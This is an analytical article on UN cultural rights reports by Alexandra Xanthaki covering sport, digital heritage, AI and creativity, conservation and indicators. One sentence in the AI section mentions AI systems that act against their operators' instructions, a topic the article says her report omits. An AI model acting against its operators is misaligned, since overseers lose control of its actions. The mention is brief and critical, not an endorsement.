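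Xanthaki replied in part that the same rules on military activity must apply to every nationality. This is a fair point, since several European armies also employ Olympic athletes, though those armies had not invaded a neighbour. The sports boycott of apartheid South Africa is harder to reconcile with her position, and her report does not discuss it. The UN General Assembly supported that boycott, which excluded athletes whatever their own conduct, and adopted a convention for the purpose in 1985. Apartheid had segregated sport itself, which is an important difference, but the precedent suggests that human rights law does not always forbid exclusion by nationality.

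The IOC's statements suggest that Xanthaki's letter gave it a human rights argument for a change it was willing to make, admitting Russian and Belarusian athletes as neutrals. Brunel goes further and says that she convinced the IOC to admit them. However, the IOC had already recommended in February 2022, before her letter, that organisers who could not exclude these athletes at short notice should accept them only as neutrals. When it began to look for a way back for them in January 2023, it cited the UN experts' concerns, and it continued to cite them when critics objected.

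The IOC did not accept all of Xanthaki's advice. It barred Russian and Belarusian teams, and anyone under contract to either country's military or security agencies, whereas she wanted the same rules for individual and team athletes. She still welcomed the result as "more nuanced". Fifteen Russians and 17 Belarusians competed as neutrals at the 2024 Paris Olympics. Just before those Games, the IOC refused a Palestinian request to exclude Israel over its military operation in Gaza. Xanthaki said only that she would keep following the issue.

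### Headscarves in France

Xanthaki wrote to the French government in October 2023 about rules that bar women and girls who wear the hijab from football, basketball, volleyball and other sports. The restrictions apply at every level, including youth and amateur competitions, and in some cases to volunteers and employees. France replied in December, but Xanthaki said the reply misinterpreted secularism and did not address human rights. She objected equally to anyone forcing women to cover themselves, and in the same report she condemned Iran's restrictions on women in sport.

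The French State must be neutral in matters of religion, and French authorities extend this duty to athletes who represent the country. The sports minister, Amélie Oudéa-Castéra, therefore announced in 2023 that no member of the French Olympic team would wear a headscarf at the Paris Games. Amateur players do not represent the State, so the French argument for restricting their dress is about keeping order. In June 2023 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, upheld the football federation's ban, ruling that neutral dress helps matches run smoothly and prevents confrontations.

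By Xanthaki's test, the ban on amateurs is the harder one to defend. Preventing fights is a legitimate aim, but a federation can punish players who start them, which is less restrictive than excluding women who have done nothing wrong. The court's independent legal adviser had recommended striking the rule down. International bodies disagree on the wider question. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee found that the face-covering ban upheld in *S.A.S. v. France* violated freedom of religion. In her migration report, Xanthaki noted this division and said only that such prohibitions needed reflection, but by 2024 she clearly opposed hijab bans in sport. Ashwini K.P.'s 2026 report also listed hijab bans among the barriers to sport, according to Global Issues' *Racism significantly impacts access to sport* (2026).

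### Transgender athletes

In October 2023 Xanthaki and four other UN experts and working groups published a joint position on gender and sport. They argued that international law protects all women, including transgender and intersex women, and that any distinction among women must be necessary, proportionate and as limited as possible. In her own report, Xanthaki applied this standard to World Aquatics, which she said had imposed a blanket ban on transgender athletes, and to World Athletics, which bars anyone who has gone through male puberty from women's events. She called such policies too broad and asked federations to justify each restriction case by case. She preferred the IOC's 2021 framework, which advised federations not to presume that transgender women have an advantage. She also wrote that insisting on calling transgender women "male" may amount to hate speech.

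Reem Alsalem, the UN expert on violence against women, did not join the statement. She reported on women and girls in sport to the same session of the General Assembly, after receiving more than 100 submissions, according to the United Nations text. Alsalem recommended that sports bodies reserve the female category for people whose biological sex is female, use a simple test in cases of doubt, and create open categories for others. She considers it unfair, and in some sports dangerous, to let athletes with a male physical advantage into women's events.

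Both experts accept fair competition as a legitimate aim but disagree about whether it requires a general rule. Xanthaki pointed out that performance also depends on training, money, nutrition and other genetic differences. This is true, but sport has a separate women's category because of average physical differences between the sexes. She cited no research on how much male advantage remains after puberty or hormone treatment, and without it she could not show that individual assessment would be fair to the other competitors. Her demand that federations produce evidence for their rules is stronger, particularly in sports where strength and size matter little.

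She also relied on the case of Caster Semenya, the South African runner who challenged a rule requiring some women to lower their natural testosterone. In 2023 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that Semenya had suffered discrimination. The court's Grand Chamber reheard the case and found in July 2025 that the Swiss courts had not given her a fair hearing, but it declined to rule on discrimination. The same year, World Athletics moved further from Xanthaki's position by introducing a genetic test for women's events.

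## Reports on digital heritage, artificial intelligence, nature and indicators, 2025 to 2026

Museums, archives and companies now scan objects, record songs and build three-dimensional models of monuments. After her work on sport, Xanthaki (2025) asked in *Digitalization of cultural heritage* who decides what they copy and who controls the copies. She accepted that digitalization can be valuable, for instance in restoring sites after the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, but rejected proposals to send a community a three-dimensional copy of an object and keep the original.

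Her standards for such projects include tests of participation, fair benefit and revisability. For participation, she gives the first say to the community that made or looks after the heritage, which for an Indigenous people means free, prior and informed consent. Others who value the heritage come next, ahead of any private company. Fair benefit is partly a copyright problem, because a company can sometimes claim new rights in a scan of something anyone is free to use, and the community may then need permission to use images of its own heritage. Revisability means that people can later reopen a decision, such as who may hear a sacred song.

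Xanthaki also wants institutions to give priority to open access, which is hard to combine with revisability. Once an archive has put a recording online for anyone to reuse, a community that changes its mind may be too late to stop its reuse. She says open access must not weaken a community's control, but in practice that depends on the archive asking the community before it publishes.

She also proposed that lawyers start speaking of a "right to cultural heritage", and cited a 2024 declaration by nine southern European culture ministers in support. Elsewhere in the report she says her own efforts helped bring about the declaration, so it is not very independent evidence.

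She presented the report to the Human Rights Council on 6 March 2025, according to GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur in the Field of Cultural Rights* (2025). The European Union's *EU Statement* (2025) described heritage as a help against disinformation. A year later, in a debate on a different report, the Marshall Islands' delegate supported her call for safeguards and community participation. The country is mapping remote atolls in three dimensions as the sea rises.

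### Artificial intelligence and creativity

Xanthaki had already worked on AI in Brunel's migration-prediction project, but her July 2025 report to the General Assembly, *Artificial intelligence and creativity* (Xanthaki, 2025), was her first full treatment of it as a cultural rights problem. She conceded that AI tools can help people imagine and create, but argued that large technology companies had "hijacked" most of them for profit. She based her case on Article 15, especially the duty of States to respect the freedom that creative activity needs. She reads this freedom as belonging to everyone, including people at work and researchers, not only recognised artists.

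She received 86 responses to a questionnaire. The report quotes artists' unions, publishers, academics and governments at length, but it quotes no submission from a major AI developer.

Xanthaki grouped the harms under seven headings, starting with the loss of creative practice. She thinks people often learn through the dull tasks that AI takes over. A doctoral student, for example, becomes a good researcher by repeatedly searching for and weighing sources. Her evidence for a loss of skills is mostly opinion from submissions. She also cites an MIT experiment on writing essays with ChatGPT, but it had only 54 participants and cannot show a lasting decline.

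Xanthaki also criticises the collection of cultural material without consent, which she calls a new form of colonialism. Her best-known example is ChatGPT's ability to redraw photographs in the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki, who opposes AI. She expects AI to make culture more uniform because models tend to reproduce common patterns, and she mentions music tools that cannot reproduce the fine variations of pitch in Indian classical music and translation tools that miss irony. A "creative divide" makes this worse, since people who have computing power and speak a major language have the most influence on what AI produces.

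The other three harms are bias, control over what audiences see, and damage to creative jobs. Models can produce stereotypes of minorities and women, and people use them to make pornographic deepfakes of women without their consent. Recommendation systems can hide unusual or political work, although Xanthaki admits they can also make an unknown singer famous, as happened with Billie Eilish.

Xanthaki relies on a November 2024 study of incomes by the International Confederation of Societies of Authors and Composers, which estimated that AI could put 24% of music creators' revenues at risk by 2028. She presents this as a warning that "creators" could lose nearly a quarter of their income, but the figure covers only music. It is also a forecast by an organisation with an interest in the outcome, since its members collect royalties.

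### The copyright cases

Xanthaki described the court cases over AI training as big companies fighting over who will profit from individuals' work. The only decision on training she discussed came in February 2025, when a US federal court held that Ross Intelligence could not rely on fair use after using Thomson Reuters material to build a legal search tool. Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without permission. The tool did not generate text, and the judge noted that he was not ruling on generative AI. Ross appealed.

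In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on generative AI in cases that writers had brought against Anthropic and Meta. Both found that training was fair use on the facts before them, though the judge in Meta's case stressed that the writers had produced little evidence of harm to their market. Anthropic still faced claims over downloading pirated books, and agreed that September to settle for $1.5 billion. According to a note in her report, Xanthaki submitted it late to include the most recent information, but it omits both June rulings. The cases also do not fit her description, because the claimants were individuals.

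The cases she did name have had mixed results for rights holders. Getty Images lost most of its claim against Stability AI at the High Court in London in November 2025. It had dropped its complaint about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain, and the judge held that the finished model was not itself an infringing copy. In the music cases, Universal settled with the start-up Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio and its rival Suno in November, in return for licensing deals. Indian publishers' claim against OpenAI was still before the Delhi High Court at the end of 2025.

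These deals count against Xanthaki's statement that AI companies "do not want to enter into licensing agreements". The statement was too broad even when she wrote it, since OpenAI had already licensed articles from the Associated Press and News Corp. But record companies and AI firms made the music deals between themselves, which is close to what she had complained about.

### The cultural rights approach

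Xanthaki's remedy is what she calls the cultural rights approach, which judges a technology by its effects on participation, diversity, consent and accountability in cultural life. For AI she gives it seven elements. One of her own examples, fashion prints that AI systems base on Maori or Nigerian motifs without consulting the communities they come from, shows what the elements would mean in practice:

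| Element | What it would mean for the motifs |
|---|---|
| AI serves human creativity and does not replace it | Maori and Nigerian designers can use the tool, but companies do not use it to do without them |
| Respect for cultural diversity, with penalties | The developer's team includes people who know what the motifs mean, and a regulator can punish neglect |
| Prevention and correction of bias | The developer discloses its training data, so that others can check how the model presents the motifs |
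| Attention to vulnerable groups | The State looks separately at the effects on Indigenous peoples and minorities |
| Participation and consent | The communities take part in decisions and can refuse |
| Impact assessment and benefit-sharing | The assessment comes before release, and the communities share in the income |
| Human control, review and remedies | The State reviews the system regularly, and the communities can complain and get redress |

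The example also leaves much open. She took it from a single submission and names no company or garment. Nigeria has more than 250 ethnic groups, so a developer cannot know whom to ask from the phrase "Nigerian heritage motifs", and two communities that share a pattern may disagree. New Zealand partly addresses this for trade marks through a committee that advises whether a design is likely to offend Maori. But that committee considers one application at a time, while developers train image models on huge collections of pictures. Removing the influence of one pattern after training is hard, so developers would have to get consent beforehand.

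Xanthaki recommends that States adopt an opt-in system, in which AI developers use only what people have agreed to share. EU law instead allows companies to mine lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder opts out. She also wants developers to disclose their training data and assess the effects on cultural rights before they release a model. She suggests a compensation fund, which States could finance by taxing the revenues of large AI platforms. She recommends independent oversight and accessible complaint procedures for people who suffer harm. She would also regulate digital replicas, because some performers accept a single payment for the use of their voice or face in thousands of projects.

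An opt-in rule would help communities that want to keep their heritage out of AI, but it could work against two of Xanthaki's other aims: data sets that represent small cultures better, and open AI tools that reduce dependence on large companies. A large company can afford to collect consents and pay for licences, but a volunteer project in a minority language may not. Her example of good practice is the work of Michael Running Wolf at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, where researchers document Indigenous languages using only data that the communities agree to share. This is a good model for a project with a few partners, but she does not explain how to apply it to a system that trains on much of the internet.

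### Whether AI can create

Xanthaki also called AI "an automatic and repetitive copy or imitation of human creativity" and wrote that purely synthetic material is not creative, however good it is. Her account of creativity relies on a submission by Saudi Arabia, which was not a party to the Covenant. It defines creativity as the capacity to produce works that are "both original and meaningful", and adds that human creativity also draws on emotion, memory and consciousness.

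She counts science as creative work, which makes the claim that AI models only imitate harder to defend. OpenAI's models have since proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (October 2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The company released the proof with a second version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. No proof existed before, so the models cannot have copied one. The result also implies two other central conjectures of analysis, including the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle. The proof is a creative work under the first half of the Saudi definition. Xanthaki could reply that the models felt nothing and had no experience to express, which may be true but is a different claim from saying that they only imitate.

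Her legal case mostly holds even if machines can be creative. Article 15 protects people, and a weaver whose patterns a company takes without consent has the same complaint whether the model imitates or invents. An illustrator will probably lose more work to a machine that invents than to one that copies poorly. The UN committee on economic, social and cultural rights reserves authors' rights under Article 15 for human beings, so a creative machine would not acquire them. Her argument about learning also holds, because a student who gets a proof from a machine has not learned how to construct one.

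The claim does affect how much could be lost under her proposals. Xanthaki wants States to safeguard the spaces for human creativity, including in science, against "encroachment by AI". Little would be lost if AI could only imitate, but if it can make discoveries that people have missed, keeping it out could deprive them of the benefits of science, which Article 15 also protects. She did not weigh this possible loss, although she had written a report on the right to science the year before.

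Xanthaki covers few of the other dangers people associate with AI. She gives one sentence to the energy that data collection uses, and does not discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks, weapons, or systems that act against their operators' instructions. This is reasonable for an expert on cultural rights, but when she calls for human control, she assumes that people will be able to understand and correct the systems they supervise.

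### Reactions to the AI report

States discussed the report on 31 October 2025 in the General Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with human rights. In the *Statement at the Third Committee of the eightieth session* (2025) from the Permanent Mission of Azerbaijan to the United Nations, the diplomat Shahriyar Hajiyev called Xanthaki's concerns about cultural diversity "indeed alarming". He wanted developers to follow "the ethical norms established in societies". Governments can agree with him without adopting the legal limits on companies, with penalties, that Xanthaki had asked for.

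Campaigners have used the report. The digital rights groups APC and Derechos Digitales (2025) cited Xanthaki in a joint submission that November, arguing that AI models trained mostly on Western material favour dominant languages, art and forms of knowledge. APC has also quoted her remark that AI "tools are not neutral". Neither use is evidence that she has changed a law or a company's practice.

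### Nature conservation

In March 2026 Xanthaki reported on conservation projects that displace the people who live on the land, a subject she had covered in her development reports. Her report drew on contributions from 30 stakeholders, including the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), according to IUCN's *‘A radical shift’* (2026). She criticised "fortress conservation", in which a government creates a protected area and removes or shuts out its inhabitants. She thought the failure to carry out existing policies was a bigger problem than the policies themselves. Her recommendations include assessments of the effect on cultural rights, prompt investigation of complaints, and free, prior and informed consent, which she again extended beyond Indigenous peoples to local communities.

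Xanthaki also argued that protecting biodiversity requires cultural diversity. This is often true, because many communities have long experience of managing forests and fisheries. But it is doubtful as a general rule, since some species do well where nobody lives and some customs harm wildlife. As with AI, her case about rights does not depend on it, because a community has a claim to take part in decisions about its land even if its presence does not benefit wildlife.

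The Council debated the report on 3 and 4 March. Most delegations welcomed it, including the Nordic and Baltic States, whose joint text appears in *HRC61* (Permanent Mission of Iceland in Geneva, 2026). In a summary for the NGO GICJ, also titled *HRC61*, Pulinets (2026) observed that many speakers treated cultural rights as a matter of preserving sites and traditions, and that few addressed communities' right to take part in decisions.

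Governments facing criticism were less friendly. Tanzania, whose removal of Maasai herders from the Ngorongoro area has drawn years of protest, said its relocations were voluntary and necessary to protect fragile ecosystems. Laos, which Xanthaki had visited in November 2024, denied restricting cultural rights. According to the United Nations' *16th Meeting*, an automatic transcript, another delegation supported Laos, arguing that her mandate covered only cultural rights and that other UN bodies were responsible for other civil and political matters. This is a weak objection to her comments on participation, because taking part in decisions that affect one's culture is itself a cultural right. Zambia was more candid, acknowledging that conservation can limit access to ancestral land without adequate consultation.

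IUCN's director general, Grethel Aguilar, called the report a "landmark" and promised to carry its recommendations forward. IUCN's more than 1,600 members include governments, so it may be able to promote the recommendations to some of the governments that run the parks.

### Indicators for cultural rights

Xanthaki planned to present guidance to the General Assembly in October 2026 on measuring how well existing commitments on cultural rights are carried out. According to Agenda 21 for culture's *Call for contributions on assessing the implementation of cultural rights*, she meant it to help States and others set benchmarks and measure progress, and to add to the UN's general framework of human rights indicators. In *Assessing the implementation of cultural rights*, a submission by the library federation IFLA, McGuire notes Xanthaki's support for the Culture2030Goal campaign, which has drafted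 targets and indicators for a separate UN goal on culture.

The General Assembly has been trying to reduce reporting by experts like Xanthaki. In 2025 it adopted a resolution to make the Third Committee's workload manageable, which is the background to ISHR's *General Assembly reporting cuts to Special Procedures mandates* (2026). The committee's 2026 session was due to run from 1 October to 20 November, according to ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026).

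UN human rights indicators usually cover a State's laws, its actions and the results for people. For the consent rule in Xanthaki's AI report, the first indicator might be whether the law requires a community's consent before a developer trains a model on its heritage. The second might be the share of such projects with documented consent, and the third the share of communities that say they could have refused. Only the third would show whether consent was real, and it is the hardest to collect. Governments more often count museum visits and arts spending, which can rise while a minority has no say in either. Comparing groups requires data that some States avoid collecting. France, for example, tightly restricts statistics on ethnicity, which would make it hard to measure whether minorities there take part in cultural life on equal terms.
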